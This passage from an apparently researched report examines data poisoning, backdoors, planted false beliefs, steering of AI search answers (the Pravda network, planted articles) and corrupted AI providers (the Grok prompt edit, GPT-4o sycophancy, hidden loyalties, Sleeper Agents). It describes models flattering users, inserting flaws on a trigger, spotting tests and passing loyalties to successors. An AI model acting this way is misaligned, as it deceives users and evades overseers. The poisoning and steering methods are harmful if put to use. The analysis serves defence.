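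The form of the poisoned documents also mattered. Some imitated conversations in which an assistant obeyed the trigger, while others stated the rule in ordinary prose, such as a note about a software repair. With the file path as the trigger, the prose worked 92.7% of the time in the largest model, compared with 3.2% for the conversations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the documents, varying their subjects and styles. Producing half a million different texts would once have taken a large staff, so AI removes one obstacle to an attack of this size, though the attacker would still have to get the texts into the training set.

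### Planting a false belief

Unlike a backdoor, a false belief has to appear in answers to ordinary questions, and the rest of the training text often contradicts it. Graf and colleagues tested something close to this by poisoning models to favour one company over its rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters and measured how often each gave a higher probability to statements favouring the chosen company.

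In the largest model, poisoning 0.001% of the text raised this preference from 52.5% to 63.7%. The poison came to about 520,000 tokens, not much more than in the 250-document study. After post-training, the difference from a clean model fell to 2.3 percentage points. Even with 0.1% poison, the difference fell from 19.0 points to 2.6. The smallest model retained about 40% of the effect, but the two largest retained less than 15%.

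Model size therefore had the opposite effect from the one Hu and colleagues found for their backdoor. Post-training may correct general opinions more easily than a rule that applies only in rare circumstances, but neither experiment tested this explanation directly. The company experiment also used smaller models, and a slight change in probabilities does not mean that a model will confidently tell users something false.

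Other researchers have planted specific false facts by training pretrained models on documents that state them. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), models typically began to treat a fact as true after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and implausible facts took more. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports a belief rate of 8% with one document per fact, 28% with 100 and 32% with 500, so documents beyond the first 100 added little. The two papers used different tests. Because both started with pretrained models, their results do not show how many pages an attacker would need to put on the web before pretraining begins.

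*Layer of Truth* (2025) continued the pretraining of existing models on false statements and found that common, concrete facts shifted more than specialised ones. The shifts were also abrupt, so a developer who tested a model at one point in training could miss a change that appeared soon afterwards.

General damage to a model follows yet another pattern. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much corrupted text worsens a model's predictions on clean text. If ε is the poisoned share, the relative increase in perplexity is roughly

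Δ ≈ *C* × ε^*a*,

where *C* and *a* depend on the model and how long it has trained. Here the share matters, so a fixed number of bad pages does less general damage as the training set grows. But larger models were more sensitive to a given share. A few hundred pages are thus a much greater danger as a hidden backdoor than as a way of making a model worse at everything.

### Can filters remove the poison?

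Ordinary quality filters mostly screen for bad writing, and poison can be well written. In the comment experiment, 5.5% of pages with planted comments passed all the filters, compared with 7.2% of pages with natural ones. Graf and colleagues did not consider the difference significant. Some developers have a model rewrite web text before training. Rewriting removed the gibberish poison but preserved about two-thirds of the false claims, because a good rewrite keeps the meaning.

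Filters for poisoned data have mixed results. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tried several on 100 poisoned examples hidden among 5,040 clean ones. Most versions caught none, and the best had an F1 score of 0.378, where 1 means catching all the poison with no false alarms. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) found that poisoning could survive defences applied to the data, in tests that included a defender who knew the exact attack and target. *TraceGuard* (2026) had more success with pairs of images and captions, suppressing a range of attacks across 19 set-ups by looking for patterns that poisoned examples share. But it also removed some clean data, and attackers who know about it may be able to adapt.

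Suppose a training set has a billion documents, 250 of them poisoned, and a filter catches 99% of the poisoned documents while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the clean ones. It would flag about a million documents, too many for people to check, and only one in 4,000 of them would be poisoned. The developer could instead delete everything flagged and lose only 0.1% of the data. Two or three poisoned documents would remain, far fewer than the 100 that failed in the gibberish study. But an attacker who expected such a filter could plant 25,000 documents, and 250 would survive. No filter tested so far comes close to catching 99% of well-disguised poison.

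Anthropic nevertheless considers poisoning "somewhat defense-favored", because the attacker must commit to the documents first, and the developer can then inspect both the data and the finished model. This advantage depends on the developer knowing what to look for. If the trigger is an ordinary file path, a developer is unlikely to try it by chance. Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check an agent's commands before they run. Such a check would stop a suspicious download but not a false statement in an answer.

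Developers can also judge text by where it came from. Graf and colleagues suggest removing reader comments before training, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post, and comparing copies of the same page from different dates. Stricter default posting rules in the publishing software WordPress would also protect many training sets, because WordPress runs 85.2% of the pages with comments in their sample.

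## Can search engines and AI answers be steered?

Outsiders can often steer AI answers on obscure subjects within days by publishing a page for the assistant to find, without poisoning any training data. They are much less successful on widely covered subjects, where accurate pages compete with theirs. Someone who controlled a search engine's ranking could push the accurate pages down, so wide coverage would offer less protection.

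### From question to answer

An AI search tool typically answers a question in five steps:

1. It rewrites the question as one or more search queries.
2. A search engine looks these up in its index, the stored record of pages its crawler has copied, and returns a list of candidates.
3. A ranking program scores the candidates for relevance and credibility.
4. The tool selects the passages that the language model will read.
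5. The model writes an answer from them and adds citations.

Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, point out that readers see sources only after the tool has chosen them. In an ordinary search, people can scroll down and compare links, but a page that ranks too low for the fourth step has no influence on an AI answer.

Citations also don't fully show what influenced an answer, since an assistant may read a page without citing it. Researchers at Washington University in St. Louis found that about one in nine claims in Google's AI summaries had no support in the cited sources, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). Someone who checks every link may therefore not find the page that misled the assistant.

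An outsider can only publish pages that might be ranked highly and selected, and anyone can find and report those pages. An insider, or an intruder with an insider's access, can change the ranking scores directly, without publishing a false page or altering any website.

### Changing the order of results

In *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME)* (2015), Epstein and Robertson tested how much the order of search results can change people's minds. They ran five randomised, double-blind experiments with 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India. Neither the participants nor the staff dealing with them knew who was in which group.

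Smithsonian Magazine's *Search Engines Can Sway Undecided Voters* reports that some participants used a mock search engine called Kadoodle to read real articles about the candidates for prime minister of Australia in the 2010 election, held two years earlier. One group saw articles favouring one candidate first, another saw those favouring the rival first, and a control group saw a mixed order. The Stream's *Could Google Sway an Election?* quotes a Wired report that support for the favoured candidate rose by more than 48%. This is a relative increase, so if 50 of 100 people supported a candidate before searching, a 48% rise would bring the number to 74.

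Epstein and Robertson also disguised the bias by moving one article with the opposite slant into third or fourth place. This did not weaken the effect, and *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME)* reports that people can be unaware that such rankings are manipulated. It reports a shift of 20% or more among undecided voters, and a much larger one in some demographic groups.

A shift of that size matters only in a close election. Suppose 90% of voters are online, and 10% of those are undecided and evenly split between two candidates. If biased rankings raise one candidate's support among them by 20%, they split 60–40, and that candidate gains a lead of

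0.9 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.018,

or 1.8% of all votes. This assumes that every undecided voter online uses the same search engine and that nothing else changes their minds before polling day.

The laboratory elections probably overstate the effect, because few of the American participants had any loyalty to an Australian party and a handful of articles may have supplied most of what they knew. In a real campaign, people also hear from friends, television and the other side's advertisements. The experiment in India partly meets this objection. Its participants had not yet voted in a real contest between Rahul Gandhi, Narendra Modi and Arvind Kejriwal, and Brookings describes the effect there as dramatic. But the experiment measured what people said after a search session arranged by researchers, not how they voted.

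*The power of Big Data to control the outcome of elections* (Epstein, 2016) reports that experiments on the effect had covered more than 10,000 people from 39 countries by 2016. More participants make it more likely that the effect is real, but they do not show how much of it lasts until polling day. Epstein also suggested that Google had already been determining the outcomes of at least a quarter of the world's national elections. The experiments cannot support this, because they measured what biased rankings could do, not whether Google's rankings were biased.

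Control of the ranking could be more powerful with AI answers than it was on Kadoodle, where users could still scroll down to the other articles. Google handles about 16 billion queries a day, according to *The Rise of AI Search* (2026), so altering one query in 100,000 would affect 160,000 searches a day. Deliberate bias by a search company is extremely difficult to detect, according to Communications of the ACM. None of the AI intrusions of 2026 described above reached a search engine's ranking, so this kind of attack remains conjecture. The known attempts at steering described below all came from outsiders.

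### The dispute over the Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers in dozens of languages. It published roughly 3.6 million articles in 2024, but one of its English-language sites had only 955 visitors a month, according to *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. NewsGuard concluded that the network was aimed at AI models rather than human readers. The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, calls this tactic "LLM grooming", after the large language models behind chatbots.

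NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. It asked about each claim in three ways: neutrally, with a question that assumed the claim was true, and as someone trying to produce misinformation. Of the 450 answers, 33.55% repeated the claim, 48.22% refuted it and 18.22% did neither. Fifty-six answers (12%) linked to Pravda articles.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues reported a much lower figure in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, 2025). On 22 April 2025, they asked four chatbots 13 yes-or-no questions, putting each question to each chatbot four times from Britain and four times from Switzerland. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited Pravda sites. Only four answers cited those sites to support a false claim.

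The two studies therefore found that Pravda pages turn up at similar rates, and differ mainly on how often chatbots endorse what the pages say. The wording of the questions explains some of this difference. NewsGuard asked "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", and six of the ten chatbots repeated the invented ban as fact. Alyukov and colleagues asked whether Zelensky had banned it, which makes it easier for a chatbot to answer no. A third of NewsGuard's prompts were also written as if by a propagandist. NewsGuard's McKenzie Sadeghi told DW that such prompts produce more falsehoods, but that the other two kinds produced some too.

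Scoring rules also affected the results. NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated a claim with only a warning to be cautious, while Alyukov and colleagues counted only answers that confirmed the claim. They accuse NewsGuard of also counting answers that flagged a claim as disinformation, but NewsGuard's published rules class those as refutations. Timing may also have helped the chatbots. Five of the 13 questions came from NewsGuard's audit, published the month before, so the chatbots could by then find articles debunking those claims.

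The choice of chatbots also has a large effect. Copilot produced 28 of the 34 answers that cited Pravda, while ChatGPT and Gemini produced none. Yet Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim, so those errors had other causes or sources.

Alyukov and colleagues attribute most of the Pravda citations to data voids, subjects on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. Their results fit this explanation well. Three of their questions were about well-known claims, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine, and none of the 96 answers cited Pravda. Five were about details found only in Pravda stories, such as 13 alleged Pentagon laboratories in Armenia, and 20 of the 160 answers (12.5%) cited Pravda. The researchers also argue that a network trying to exploit data voids would concentrate on niche subjects, whereas Pravda translates everything it can get.

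That is a good argument about how the network works, but a data void and deliberate manipulation can both be present. If no reliable source has covered a subject, whoever floods the web with articles about it will supply the answer, whether or not they knew about the gap. An essay on Lawfare discusses both data voids and grooming. Neither study shows that Pravda has corrupted any model's training, because a link to a recent article is evidence that the model retrieved the article, not that it was trained on it.

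### Later tests of Russian claims

Web access has made chatbots more willing to answer, but they also repeat falsehoods more often. In NewsGuard's August 2025 audit, the share of responses that repeated falsehoods rose from 18% to 35% in a year, while refusals fell from 31% to zero, according to beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*. Among the questions that chatbots answered, the share with falsehoods rose from about 26% to 35%, so roughly half of the overall increase came from answering questions that chatbots had previously refused.

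In 2026, NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots 30 questions about current events, such as the shelling of a Ukrainian monastery. The chatbots refuted false claims about these events roughly three-quarters of the time. The think tank Demos tested five models the same year and found that about one in six answers supported claims by a sanctioned Russian outlet, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026). Another 31% used the outlet's claims without naming the source.

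The highest rates come from Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), which deliberately chose subjects that mainstream media had not covered. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated the claims in about 70% of answers. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of those answers and Mistral in 48%, or about 20% and 34% of all their answers. Asked eight times whether Russia had taken the village of Volnoye, Mistral gave answers ranging from an unqualified yes to a statement that there was no evidence.

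| Test | Questions | Answers | False or contested claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, early 2025 | 15 Pravda claims, asked in three ways | 450 | 34% repeated |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 13 yes-or-no questions, 10 on narrow claims | 416 | 5% supported |
| Demos, in InternetUA, July 2026 | Claims by one sanctioned outlet | 3,000 | About 17% supported |
| NPR, July 2026 | 15 claims about current events, asked in two ways | 180 | About 25% not clearly refuted |
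| Global Disinformation Index, October 2026 | Claims without mainstream coverage | 256 | About 70% repeated, 20–34% presented as true |

These percentages don't estimate how often ordinary users receive propaganda, because the testers chose questions on which they knew false claims existed. Google told NPR that such queries are rare. The percentages do suggest that coverage matters a great deal, although the tests also used different models and scoring.

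Ordinary search is not a safe alternative either. NPR checked search results on the subject, and the first page offered only false information more often than chatbots failed to challenge falsehoods. The AI summaries above the results failed more often than the links below them. Google's summaries usually refuted the false claim, while most of Bing's did not.

Blocking known propaganda sites has had little visible effect on AI answers. Global Disinformation Index gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude. The number of answers whose search results included those sites fell from 30 out of 34 to one, but the number that agreed with the false claim hardly changed. The test was too small to detect a modest difference. NewsGuard had warned that blocking Pravda would not block the state media and influencers it copies from.

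### Planting a claim on purpose

Experiments with invented claims give clearer evidence of cause, because the experimenter is the claims' only source. In 2026, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain posted an article on a personal website ranking technology journalists by how many hot dogs they could eat, with himself first. It took 20 minutes to write, according to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026). Germain said in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that Google and ChatGPT were repeating the claim within 24 hours. Claude did not repeat it. Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* notes that hardly anyone had searched for the subject before, which made the results easy to dominate.

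Liu and colleagues ran a much larger test on ten Chinese and Western AI search services in April 2026. They published 27 articles on nine popular platforms, such as Medium and YouTube, and put distinctive details in each to make it recognisable later. One third of the articles described an invented concept, one third described an invented product, and the rest took a position on an already widely discussed subject. The table shows the results for the first week. Its percentages cover only services that cited the articles, from the day of their first citation.

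| Subject | Services that cited the articles | Answers citing them | Answers repeating planted details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| Invented product | 3 of 10 | 36.4% | 4.7% |
| Widely discussed opinion | 3 of 10 | 18.8% | 3.5% |

Across all services, subjects and days, 17.5% of 1,004 answers cited a planted article and 7.5% repeated its details. The invented product was as new to the web as the concept, but it probably competed with real products, which also come up when people ask what to buy. In a second test, nine of ten other invented subjects appeared in at least one service's answers, and 28.8% of 2,100 answers repeated a planted detail.

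The researchers' choice of site mattered more than the number of articles they published. They wrote matching pairs of articles about little-known places and put one of each pair on a site that AI services often cite. That article always appeared in answers first. On rarely cited sites, the best result took 20 articles, and 40 articles on a self-hosted WordPress site got no citations within a week. Germain succeeded with a personal website, however, so the pattern has exceptions.

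AI assistants can also keep repeating a planted claim after its source is deleted, so the publisher may be unable to withdraw it straight away. The researchers deleted all 27 articles after 11 days, but ByteDance's assistant Doubao kept citing the invented concept until the experiment ended four days later.

Companies already sell services to steer AI answers, under the name generative engine optimisation. For $14, one seller put 13 posts about an invented imaging method on five platforms in 28 minutes, and within another hour the chatbot Doubao cited one and repeated its details. This was a single purchase, on a subject with no competing content. These experiments all used harmless claims for safety, so they do not show whether the assistants would be more careful about a drug dose.

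### How few sites do AI answers cite?

Before planting anything, Liu and colleagues asked the ten services 120 questions each and collected 17,211 citations. The share of a service's citations that went to the 20 most-cited sites ranged from 20.5% at DeepSeek to 70.8% at Baidu's Wenxin. *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (2026) found that the Qwen app drew 22,000 citations from just 975 sites.

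The concentration of news citations differs greatly between AI companies. Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, analysed 366,000 citations from real conversations and found that 9% led to news sites. Twenty outlets received 67.3% of the news citations from OpenAI's models, compared with 31.9% for Google's and 28.5% for Perplexity's. *Don't Measure Once* (2026) measured concentration in consumer subjects such as electronics and property with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all sites receive equal numbers of citations and close to 1 when one site receives nearly all of them. The average was 0.715, and Google's AI Mode was the most concentrated at 0.782.

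Concentration can make answers harder or easier to manipulate, depending on who can publish on the favoured sites. A stranger cannot post an article on Reuters, the news source that OpenAI's models cited most, and Yang found that low-credibility outlets rarely appeared. But in Liu and colleagues' study, ordinary users could publish on an average of 12.7 of the 20 sites that each service cited most. When the researchers tried to open accounts and post on 22 such platforms, 15 had low or medium barriers to both. Reddit, the top source for Google's AI search and for Grok, was among the harder ones because its communities delete many newcomers' posts.

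Those barriers would not stop an intruder at a favoured site, who could alter pages that already had a good reputation. Some favoured sites also belong to the company that runs the assistant. Doubao gave 25.9% of its citations to ByteDance's own sites, 13.5 times the share those sites received elsewhere. One break-in at such a company could affect both the articles and the assistant that recommends them.

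Users put little pressure on companies to choose better sources. When users compared two AI answers side by side, Yang found no significant link between which answer they preferred and the quality of the news outlets each one cited.

### When several assistants agree

People often check a doubtful answer by asking another assistant. This works well only if the second assistant can make different mistakes. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and each assistant confirms 90% of true claims and 20% of false ones. After one confirmation, the odds that the claim is true are 0.9 to 0.2, which is a probability of 82%. An independent second confirmation multiplies the odds:

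(0.9 / 0.2)² = 20.25,

so the probability rises to 95%. But if the second assistant finds the same page through the same index and simply repeats it, the probability stays at 82%. If that happens half the time, it rises only to 88%.

Because DuckDuckGo and other products rely on Bing's index, an intruder who changed Bing's ranking could mislead several of them at once, and each would seem to confirm the others. Products with separate indexes can also repeat the same error if those indexes contain the same false page. For example, Google and ChatGPT made the same false claim about hot dogs because both relied on Germain's article.

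Assistants that share a search index can still give different answers, because each selects passages in its own way and uses its own model. In NPR's test, DuckDuckGo's summaries refuted more false claims than Bing's. NewsGuard reports that when Copilot was asked in Mandarin how many Taiwanese had signed a petition to impeach their president, it repeated a false figure from a site in a network of 13 fake news sites. When NPR's testers asked about such a petition, ChatGPT warned that the numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media. A disagreement like this is a useful warning. When assistants agree, it is better to open their sources and count how many people or organisations independently established the fact.

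Even that count can mislead. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found Pravda sites among the sources of Wikipedia articles and of Community Notes, the corrections users add to posts on X. A claim that reaches an assistant through Wikipedia looks more reliable than the same claim on a Pravda site.

### Cheap text and its limits

Generative AI has made it much cheaper to fill the web with plausible text. NPR reports that at least one pro-Kremlin site has published more since its operators began using generative AI. Such text also reaches AI answers. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment, and a detection program classed about 16% of the cited sources as AI-generated. The detector can make mistakes, and a page written by AI may be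 accurate, so this figure doesn't show how many sources were false.

Publishing more about the same subject brings diminishing returns. When Liu and colleagues increased the number of articles from one to 20, citations rose only about fivefold, from 24 to 128. They used a different invented subject for each number of articles, so the subjects may explain some of the difference. Similarly, the Pravda network published millions of articles but appeared in only about a tenth of answers, even though testers had mostly built the questions around its own stories.

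Cheap AI-generated text is probably more useful to an attacker for covering many subjects than for dominating one. An attacker could have a model write one page for each of 10,000 questions that nobody has answered well, in whatever languages readers use. Many of these questions would be trivial, but some would concern a local election or a small company's finances. A factory fire that only one regional newspaper covered would also be an easy target, especially if the newspaper blocked AI crawlers.

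Reputation is a stronger limit, because ranking programs place established sites higher and some platforms restrict new accounts. Attackers can get around this by using old accounts. The $14 seller posted from accounts that had previously advertised unrelated businesses. AI agents could maintain many such accounts for months and give them believable histories, though none of these experiments tested that.

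Competition from other sources is the biggest limit on outsiders' ability to steer answers. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR that AI tools give more inaccurate answers when there are many dubious sources and few reliable ones. Alyukov and colleagues suggest that search companies work with news organisations to fill data voids before others do. AI can help news organisations write and translate articles, but reporters still have to find out what happened, so propagandists can publish sooner.

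## What could a corrupted AI provider do to its users?

An AI provider could change the answers all its users receive without publishing anything. Propagandists who flood the web have to compete with accurate sources, but a provider controls which sources its model reads and how the model uses them. An insider, an intruder, a misaligned model or the company's managers could make such a change. ChatGPT gets more than half of the web visits to the seven largest assistants, so a change to its answers would reach a large part of the public.

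### Where one change reaches everyone

When someone types a question into a chatbot, the company's software adds text the user never sees. This text starts with the company's standing instructions, usually called the system prompt, which can tell the model what tone to take or which sources to distrust. The software may also add stored notes about the user, such as their job or an illness they mentioned last month. In some services, a router then picks which of the company's models will answer, often to save money on easy questions. The chosen model's weights determine what it writes. Separate programs called filters check the question and the answer and can block either.

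| Place | Who can change it | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions | Staff who can edit the text | What the company publishes, or what users coax out of the model |
| Weights | Training staff, and anyone who can replace the stored model file | A new version if the company announces it, otherwise only different behaviour |
| Filters | Safety and operations staff | Refusals, but rarely the rule behind them |
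| Routing | Engineers who run the service | Sometimes the name of the model that answered |
| Stored memory | The user, the company's engineers, and sometimes an outsider whose web page the assistant reads | Users can usually read their own saved notes, but nobody else's |

Standing instructions are the easiest to change, because an edit takes effect without any training. They are also the easiest to publish, but few companies did so when the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) compared seven in July 2025. Anthropic had published the instructions for its website and phone apps since August 2024, except the parts that describe the model's tools. xAI had started publishing its instructions in May 2025. OpenAI and Google published none for their leading models. Meta, DeepSeek and Zhipu let people download their models and write their own instructions, but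 did not disclose those used in the companies' own chatbots.

Users may not notice when a provider changes a model's weights, because the product keeps its name. During GPT-4o's first year, OpenAI made five major updates to the model in ChatGPT, and users saw "GPT-4o" throughout. People who download an open-weight model can at least check that their file matches everyone else's, but those who use it through a company's website have to trust that the company runs the published file.

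An attacker who wanted to deceive only some people, as the Notepad++ attackers did, could use routing. The router could send chosen users, or questions on one subject, to an altered model while everyone else, including outside testers, got the normal one. An attacker could also use memory to target particular users, because it contains notes the model can use to identify them. Changing one user's notes would affect only that user, but changing the software that writes or reads the notes would affect everyone with memory switched on.

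### The edit to Grok

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, answers questions in public on the social network X. On 14 May 2025, someone changed its standing instructions there. Grok then began replying to questions about baseball, video games and the name of a streaming service with comments about "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim Musk has often promoted. When the computer scientist Jen Golbeck showed it a photograph from a dog show and asked "is this true?", it also replied about "white genocide", according to Newsday (2025).

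Users noticed within hours. New York Times reporter Aric Toler was the first to document the behaviour, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025), and other news outlets confirmed it. The replies had largely stopped by Thursday. Late that day, nearly two days after the edit, xAI said that an employee had bypassed its review process and made an "unauthorized modification" telling Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

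xAI restored the old instructions and announced three reforms, which IT-Online lists. It would publish Grok's instructions on GitHub, add checks so that employees could not change them without review, and set up a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock. If xAI's account is right, this was misuse by an insider, and one person was able to change what Grok told people all over the world.

It was also the second such case in three months. In February 2025, Grok briefly withheld answers that named Musk and Donald Trump as spreaders of misinformation. Nolan (2025) reports in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* that xAI blamed an unapproved change by an employee who had come from OpenAI. An instruction can therefore suppress information as a filter does, and inspecting the filters would not reveal it.

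Publishing the instructions has helped less than xAI hoped. In July 2025 Grok produced antisemitic posts, and xAI partly blamed a line in its instructions telling Grok not to fear offending "people who are politically correct". Willison could not find that line in the published history. xAI was copying its instructions to GitHub by hand, and Willison suggested automating this. Instructions also don't explain everything a chatbot does. The Decoder reports that Grok's answers about Musk and Trump stayed softer after xAI removed the February edit, and suspects changes to the weights or to other controls. New material on the web could also have altered the answers, and outsiders had no way to tell which was the cause.

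People noticed the May edit because it was so clumsy. Golbeck thought that whoever made it had meant the response to appear much less often. If Grok had brought up the claim only when people asked about South Africa, most of them would have had no reason to suspect an edit. The edit was also easier to discover because thousands of people could see the same odd replies on X. In a private chat, each user would have seen one strange answer and might have taken it for an ordinary mistake.

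### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's case was an accident involving the model's weights. The company began releasing an update to GPT-4o on 24 April 2025, and all of ChatGPT had it by the next day. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement on the matter, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*.

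The cause was in how OpenAI trains a model after pretraining. The model writes answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer. OpenAI believes that this signal and several other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Each change had looked beneficial when the company tested it alone.

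OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. Its automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and released the update because the trial users had liked it. A provider cannot rely on trial users to catch a fault they enjoy, so an attacker could help a corrupted model pass such checks by making it a little more pleasant than the one it replaced.

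Complaints and internal monitoring had made the problem clear by Sunday 27 April. Late that night OpenAI changed the standing instructions, which removed much of the effect. These instructions are the quickest part of a chatbot to change, whether to corrupt it or to repair it. On Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. It could finish the repair only because it had kept an older version that it trusted.

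Afterwards the company added tests for flattery and said it would block a release over faults in a model's behaviour even if user ratings were good. It also planned to let volunteers try some versions before release, and promised to announce even subtle updates. It had not announced this update in advance because it expected few people to notice it.

### Hidden loyalties

Both faults showed in ordinary conversations. A hidden loyalty would be more worrying. A model with one secretly favours a person, a company, a government or its own aims, and behaves normally whenever the loyalty is irrelevant. It might give good legal advice for years, then give slightly worse advice to anyone in a dispute with the person it served. An insider or an intruder could plant the loyalty by adding examples to the training data or by replacing the finished model file. A misaligned model could plant it in its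 successor while helping to train it.

Experiments support several parts of this scenario. Five poisoned examples were enough in one of the fine-tuning experiments, so an attacker with access to the final stages of training would need far less material than one who has to put pages on the web.

Hidden behaviour can also survive attempts to train it away. In the 2024 paper *Sleeper Agents*, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. The behaviour persisted through standard safety training, most strongly in the largest models. When they trained a related model on prompts that brought out its bad behaviour, it sometimes just became better at recognising the exact trigger.

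A loyal model might not need a trigger if it could tell when someone was testing it. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so pre-release tests could miss dangerous abilities.

There is also some evidence that a model can pass its traits to its successors. OpenAI trains its models partly on ideal answers "written by humans or existing models", so one model's habits could pass to the next. *Subliminal Learning* (2025) reports an experiment in which a model that preferred owls generated only lists of numbers. A second model trained on those lists also came to prefer owls, although neither a filter nor a human reader would have found any reference to owls in them. The effect generally disappeared when the two models had started from different base models, which suggests that a newly pretrained successor would be harder to corrupt this way.

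The rest of the scenario is supported by argument rather than experiments. A rule such as "insert a flaw if the year is 2024" is far simpler than a loyalty, which requires a model to work out what would benefit someone in situations its trainers never foresaw. A broad loyalty would also affect more answers, giving people more chances to notice a pattern. The experimenters planted the hidden behaviour themselves, so their results do not show how likely a model is to develop a loyalty on its own or to pass one on deliberately.

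Inheritance would also have to be very reliable. Suppose each new generation of a model has an 80% chance of picking up its predecessor's loyalty. The chance that it survives five generations is

0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33,

or about one in three. At 50% per generation it would be about 3%. A loyalty would therefore tend to die out unless someone kept renewing it. Those who worry most about the scenario expect a capable model to do the renewing, by choosing training examples or adjusting the scores for its successor's answers.

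The agent that replaced a trusted software image inside OpenAI was not trying to influence a future model, but an attacker could replace a model file in the same way if its storage were as weakly protected.

A hidden loyalty would be much harder to fix than the faults in Grok and GPT-4o. Engineers can read a standing instruction and delete it, but nobody can yet reliably detect a loyalty in a model's weights. OpenAI could return to a trusted version of GPT-4o that was only days out of date. If several generations of models had inherited a loyalty before anyone found it, the last clean version might be years old, and the company would have to choose between a much weaker model and one it could not trust.

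### How far can a chatbot move opinion?

AI is already more persuasive than skilled people in open argument. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, first released in June 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the main ones, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a human or AI persuader, and then rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. In the first experiment, conversations with a persuader typically lasted 14 minutes.

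| Human persuaders | Shift they caused, in points | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the policies, got about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Before their second attempt, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. AI also raised more than three times as much real money for a charity as professional fundraisers did.

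AI's advantage seems to come mostly from how much it can write. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54-word replies, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When the AI had to match human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

Persuasiveness also varies by provider. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people and found that they outperformed standard campaign advertisements. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least.

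Everyone in these experiments had agreed to a conversation about the subject. A corrupted provider would have to work on people who came for help with an email or a recipe. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something much closer to that. They randomly gave 3,160 people one of three things:

- a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally
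- an ordinary chatbot
- an ordinary chatbot, followed by a single openly persuasive conversation

Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy, while the one open conversation moved it by 21 points. On the researchers' finer scale, the shifts were 0.034 and 0.36 standard deviations, so the open conversation had about eleven times the effect. The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot make people sit through an argument.

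This is the best evidence so far on quiet steering, and it is fairly reassuring. A provider that waits for a subject to arise gets few chances to steer users, and one that raises the subject itself is likely to be noticed, as Grok was. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) adds that every campaign and intelligence agency has access to the technology, yet it has had no clear effect on politics. That is weaker evidence, because campaigns must first win people's attention, which a provider already has.

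One point could still matter in a very close election. Suppose 30% of voters use one assistant, and covert argument moves 1 in 100 of them from one side to the other. That is 0.3% of all votes, and it changes the gap between two candidates by

2 × 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.006,

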